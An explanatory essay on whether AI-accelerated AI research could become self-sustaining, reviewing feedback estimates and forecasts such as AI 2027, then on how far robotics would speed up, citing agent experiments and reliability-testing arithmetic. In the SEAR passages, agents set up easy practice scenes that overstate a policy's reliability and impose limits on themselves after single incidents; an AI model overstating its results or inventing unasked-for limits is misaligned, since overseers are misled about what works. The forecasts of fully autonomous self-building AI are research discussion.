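In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham's group, which includes both of them, calls the findings inconclusive. A major uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, a fixed set of chips will run fewer and fewer useful experiments.

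The best evidence that progress in AI methods depends partly on computing power comes from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham's group cites. Pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements therefore pay off mainly in large training runs, and a company with excellent AI researchers but no extra chips might be unable to test or use their best ideas.

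A METR experiment suggests that thinking has a limit too. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on people declined much more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run, so another run might level off later.

By contrast, METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and says it saw no evidence that experiments, training compute, data or a lack of new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months (quoted by thezvi). This is the most direct published evidence, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current one.

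Gundlach's result also might not hold if chips ran short. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university groups already do. In fact, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more. That loop is slower than a software-only one because it requires new data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

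The evidence suggests that experiments are not slowing Anthropic much today. It doesn't show that experiments would keep up if the amount of AI thinking rose a hundredfold while the number of chips tripled.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Nine economists, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if people, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. This conclusion is from the September version of their paper, which first appeared in July 2026.

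In their calculation, they examine how much research effort rises with *A* instead of assuming that it rises in proportion to *A*. Based on past increases in computing power, they estimate that doubling *A* raises a model's score on the Epoch index, their measure of ability, by about 4.5 points. Since λ/β is about 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

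To see what AI has delivered so far, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did nothing for engineers' productivity at the start of that period. Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

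or 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. In the terms of the simple model, doubling *A* has raised research effort by about 48%, when it needed to rise by 100%.

The true figure for this period is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and speeding up engineers raises research effort by a smaller percentage because research also needs chips. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably grown. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues note that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

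The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that AI software improves tenfold a year, instead of threefold. If that were right, λ/β would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, and the 9% would already exceed it. The lower estimate fits the index better, though. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, threefold software growth should raise it by about 17 points a year, and tenfold growth by about 25.

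In a note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Does METR's later assessment change the answer?

Two months after the September version, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It is tempting to conclude that the feedback has crossed the threshold, but weaker feedback can have the same effect. Let *f* be its strength, with the threshold at 1. Extra progress from outside, such as more staff, makes AI better at research, which adds *f* times as much progress again. That adds *f*² more, and so on. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, the pace of software progress eventually settles at

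$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

times what it would have been without feedback. With *f* at 0.5, the pace doubles and stays there. The September estimate corresponds to an *f* of about 0.56, which would eventually make software progress 2.3 times as fast. If half of the old progress came from growing compute, as in the earlier example, research at Anthropic had to speed up 2.8 times to bring the total to 1.9 times its old pace, and that takes an *f* of 0.64. Only when *f* reaches 1 does the sum have no limit.

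*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. Rapid progress can occur below 1, and a system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A doubled pace could therefore occur above or below 1. A more informative test is whether the pace is still rising while staff and chips grow at their old rates, but one year of scores is too short to tell.

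The average answer in the staff polls on productivity doubled within a few months, which allows another rough check. At the threshold of 15% a point, productivity would double after a gain of about five points, which takes Anthropic's models two months at their recent rate of about 29 points a year. If "a few months" means three or four, even the increase reported in the polls falls short of the threshold. This check assumes that Anthropic's version of the index uses the same units as Epoch's, and the polls are weak evidence anyway.

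The assessment makes the September conclusion less secure, because METR sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration. But METR published no estimate of *f*, and the data needed to make one, such as how Anthropic divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI agents, is not public.

### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement often predict different events. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." In May 2026, Jack Clark forecast a 60% chance of such a system by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation and doesn't require feedback above the threshold, because each successor could still be harder to build than the last, even in a fully automated laboratory.

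The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. They concern an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the group's August 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait from August 2026 is then

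$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which ends in May 2028. The 20-fold target matters little, since a 32-fold one adds less than four months. The starting point matters much more. If today's speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would move to 2030.

Forecasts based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates. The group finds this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August forecasts are slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, gives a 60% probability by January 2030. He lowered it from the model's 70%, which seemed too confident.

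This calculation extends a trend and needs no feedback. The group's full model includes feedback, because AI research raises the growth rate of the software that does the research. The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train a new model before an improvement can be used, which makes the fastest take-offs less likely. Automating coding alone would not be enough for a fast take-off. If coding is half of research, Amdahl's law implies that making it 20 times faster makes research as a whole only 1.9 times faster. The rest of research depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this skill on checkable tasks, while agents using the older Opus 4.8 did badly on open research questions.

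All of these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't intervene.

Other forecasts vary widely:

- Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, and gets close to full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first.
- Dwarkesh Patel expected in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The second step relies on strong feedback that also reaches well beyond AI research.
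- Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures model, in METR's *Notes*, puts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It dates from February 2026, before much of the recent evidence.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) on whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the quality of the software. The median expert put the probability at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups answered before Anthropic's models sped up, so their estimates would probably be higher now. But an outside boost to chips or staff could also produce a threefold acceleration, so even these forecasts don't isolate the effect of feedback.

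Sceptics mostly doubt that rising scores make AI much better at research. If Ramez Naam is right that OpenAI's models have not improved on tasks from its real research, an extra point on the index adds almost nothing to research effort there, and there is almost no feedback. That is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence from Anthropic, unless the two companies use AI very differently or OpenAI's tasks don't measure the kind of help that matters.

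Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes the recent gains to training on answers that software can check. He argues that agents copied from one model lack the variety of ideas that repeated improvement needs, and compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues partly supports him, finding no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

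His argument is stronger against an acceleration in every field than against one in AI software. Many software improvements are easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a training run reaches the same score with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Coding and mathematics could then advance very quickly while progress stayed slow wherever success is hard to measure.

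## Would faster AI research make robots improve faster too?

Faster AI research would probably speed up robotics, but less than it would speed up software. Part of the work is programming: writing training code, designing rewards, building simulators and labelling recordings. AI agents can already do much of this. The rest happens in the physical world and takes time. Robots have to attempt tasks, parts have to wear out before anyone knows how long they last, factories have to build the machines, and someone has to decide whether the robots are safe around people.

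Suppose each kind of work takes half of a project's time. By Amdahl's law, agents that do the software half ten times as fast make the whole project

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed. They could do better only if they also reduced the amount of physical work.

### Rewards written by a language model

Reward design was one of the first parts of robotics that a language model took over. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the software trained a policy with each. GPT-4 then received a summary of how the parts of the best reward had behaved during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each task took five searches of five rounds, or up to 400 training runs, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

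According to the abstract, these rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in another, which is 24 of 29. People also supplied the measure of success that GPT-4 used to improve its rewards. Even so, a 2023 language model was already competitive with specialists at designing rewards, which they did by trial and error.

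### Agents that develop whole policies

*From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in January 2026, gave agents much more of the job. Its system, RoboCoach, edits the training code, starts a training run, and reads the error messages and training curves. A vision-language model describes what the robot did in videos of its attempts. A second agent then decides whether to continue from the latest version, return to an earlier one or start again.

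Lei and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 simulated tasks. When the models wrote their code in one go, the resulting policies succeeded 39% of the time on average. With RoboCoach, the average success rate rose to 73%, compared with 60% for the reference code that came with the simulators. Six of the seven models beat the reference.

The reference code is a weak stand-in for a human expert. It lifted a peg upright in 12% of attempts, while six of the seven models reached 100% on that task without any feedback. On the harder task of hanging up a tool, the best result with RoboCoach was 8%. On the tasks that started from working code, the loop never lowered a model's score in cases where the code ran both with and without the loop. This suggests that the system keeps its best-scoring attempt, so some of the smaller gains may be luck.

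The evidence from real robots is weaker. On four tasks in two laboratories, RoboCoach's policies had an average success rate of 68%, compared with 51% for the reference policies, but each policy had only 10 or 18 attempts per task. The published rates correspond to 42 successes in 56 attempts for RoboCoach's policies and 32 in 56 for the reference policies, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

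Writing code that runs is much easier than producing a robot that works. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, wrote simulated training environments. On three of the tasks, nine of its ten environments ran without error, but none produced a successful policy. A system built specifically to write such environments produced successful policies in nine, four and four of its ten runs on the same tasks.

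### Project Fetch

Using a robot also takes a lot of ordinary software work, such as connecting a laptop to its sensors. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 test of how much Claude helped with this work. Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

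The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team discarded the easiest connection method because of wrong information online and eventually needed a hint. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself.

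With one team on each side, a single decision could have changed the result. All the participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

The sequel removed the people almost entirely. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the total times were:

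| Who did the work | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Over ten months, Claude became about 19 times as fast at connecting and programming the robot as the team with Claude had been. This is a large improvement, but both teams were beginners, and an experienced robotics engineer would have been much faster than either. The model also still failed at the final goal of fetching, which a researcher with more robotics experience did manage to program.

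### Agents with their own robots

More recent experiments let agents run the physical trials too. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) gave coding agents up to eight two-armed robots. People first provided a few minutes of examples of success and failure, and helped the agents write programs to reset the scene and evaluate each attempt. Without further human help, the agents then chose training methods, ran them on the robots and shared their code.

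Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. For inserting a pin into a hole, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight robots therefore learned only about two and a half times as fast as one. On the block task, they used about 16 robot-hours in total, compared with about five for a single robot.

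Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99%, but they allow the robot eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each attempt would succeed within eight attempts 99% of the time.

Faster AI would have helped in this experiment, because the robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model. It would not have removed the difference between simulation and reality. All three agents tested on the block task solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

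*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' own trials can also overstate how reliable a policy is. The agents practised on real robots for up to 12 hours per task and could stop after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs ended that way, and a person then tested each of the six resulting policies in ten new scenes. Only one policy succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in just four each.

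The agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. Claude Opus 5, for example, practised turning the T-shaped block by more than 90 degrees in 10 of 64 starts, while six of the ten test scenes required it. Running more trials per day will not fix this unless the agent also sets up harder scenes.

People may still be better at some of the decisions. Yu (2026, *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*) built a system that can train robot policies without an operator and accepts a new version only when measurements support it. In the one series of policies Yu measured, the versions the system chose were no better than those a person chose.

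### How many trials does reliability take?

Even if an agent could design a perfect policy in a second, somebody would have to check it. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a run without failures has to be long enough that

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad n \ge \frac{3}{p}.$$

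Ten successes in a row, the stopping rule in SEAR, rule out only failure rates above about 26%. At five minutes per attempt, stricter standards take much longer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Time with one robot | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours | 3 minutes' work each, at least one attempt |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | about 15 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days | 2.5 hours |
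| 0.01% | 29,956 | 104 days | 25 hours |

A robot that barely meets the standard will usually fail this test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure. To pass four times out of five, it would need a true failure rate of about 0.075%. A test that allows some failures requires more attempts. The count also restarts after a substantial change to the policy, so an agent that writes ten new versions a day produces them much faster than one robot can test them.

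Fleets shorten the wait because a hundred robots can make a hundred attempts at once, but they can't speed up processes within a single machine, such as wear. If a gripper's rubber pads wear through after 200 hours, a thousand robots working for one hour each will not reveal it. In SEAR, pads did wear through during practice. A fleet in one laboratory also shares the same lighting, tables and objects, so 3,000 attempts there provide little evidence of how the robots would perform in a kitchen with a glass table.

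An accurate simulator can save even more time by rejecting bad versions before they reach a robot. If it reduces a hundred candidates to one, physically testing for a 1% failure rate takes 25 hours instead of 2,500. But the simulator must model the causes of failure correctly, and only real trials can show whether it does. Wang and colleagues also moved their system to a robot hand with 22 joints, which was hard to simulate accurately. The hand learned to type on a number pad within two and a half hours.

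Safety approval is an extreme case of slow real-world testing. Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tasks without an injury. One robot would need 28 years of continuous work, and a thousand robots would need about ten days. But those robots would have to work around people before anyone had shown that they were safe, so developers would start with supervised robots in restricted areas and expand slowly. Better AI could help by finding dangerous situations to test, but regulators would have to trust its choices.

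### How many humanoid robots are there?

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of them factory arms.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. Omdia put shipments by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree at about 4,200, while Unitree reported more than 5,500. Analysts also differ on whether a robot with two arms and wheels counts as a humanoid. Shipment counts don't show how many robots are working, since many of the buyers are laboratories, universities and companies collecting training data.

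Robot prices are easier to find but can be misleading. Unitree launched its G1 at about $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at about $5,900 in 2025. These are list prices for small robots, and capable hands cost extra.

Working life is the least certain of the three. The Federation assumes industrial robots last 12 years when it estimates how many are in use. Few humanoids have been in use for more than two or three years, so nobody can yet measure their typical lifespan. A $16,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year costs $0.67 an hour if it lasts 12 years, but $4 an hour if it lasts two, not counting repairs, electricity and supervision.

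### A short lag or a long one?

*AI 2027*, a prominent scenario from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a short lag. In it, superintelligent AI directs the conversion of car factories, and robot production reaches a million a month within about a year. Reaching that rate from Omdia's figure of 13,000 robots for 2025 requires nearly ten doublings of annual output. That would take until the mid-2030s at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at one every four months.

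Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, expects a long lag. At the start of 2026, he predicted that robot hands in practical use would remain far clumsier than human hands beyond 2036. He argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, while developers mostly train robots on video.

Anthropic has moved toward expecting a shorter lag but hasn't settled on a date. In 2025, it said it was unclear how much of a bottleneck physical testing would be. After the sequel, Ilie and colleagues wrote that models had learned to build their own software tools surprisingly quickly, and that it would be "unwise to rule out the same trajectory in hardware".

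These forecasts differ mainly on whether better thinking can replace physical experience. In the example at the start, making software agents ten times as fast made the project only 1.8 times as fast. If the agents also found methods that needed a tenth as much physical work, the project would go ten times as fast. A short lag depends on something like the second case, and on factories expanding just as quickly.

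There is evidence that better methods can replace some of the demonstrations and practice a robot needs. Mirrored training scenes, described earlier, made a robot arm far more reliable at new positions without extra demonstrations. An agent can also save a skill as code, such as a good grasping routine, so that another doesn't have to discover it through practice. In SEAR's hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without saved skills and 60.6% with skills that Opus 5 had saved.

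But SEAR's agents also drew bad lessons from their physical experience. In 87 of 116 failed or partly failed tests on real robots, the policy stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself, usually after a single incident during practice. One agent decided that its arm could reach only 49 cm, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 56 cm. A better or more cautious researcher might have avoided that mistake, either by thinking harder or by trying the longer reach.

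Faster AI research can help robots learn skills more efficiently, but testing those skills is harder to speed up because the number of trials depends on the required failure rate, not the designer's ingenuity. New skills may therefore appear in laboratories within a few years of the software advances that enable them, with widespread use coming later. The lag should be shortest for jobs like parcel sorting, where mistakes do little harm and the robot's ordinary work provides the trials.
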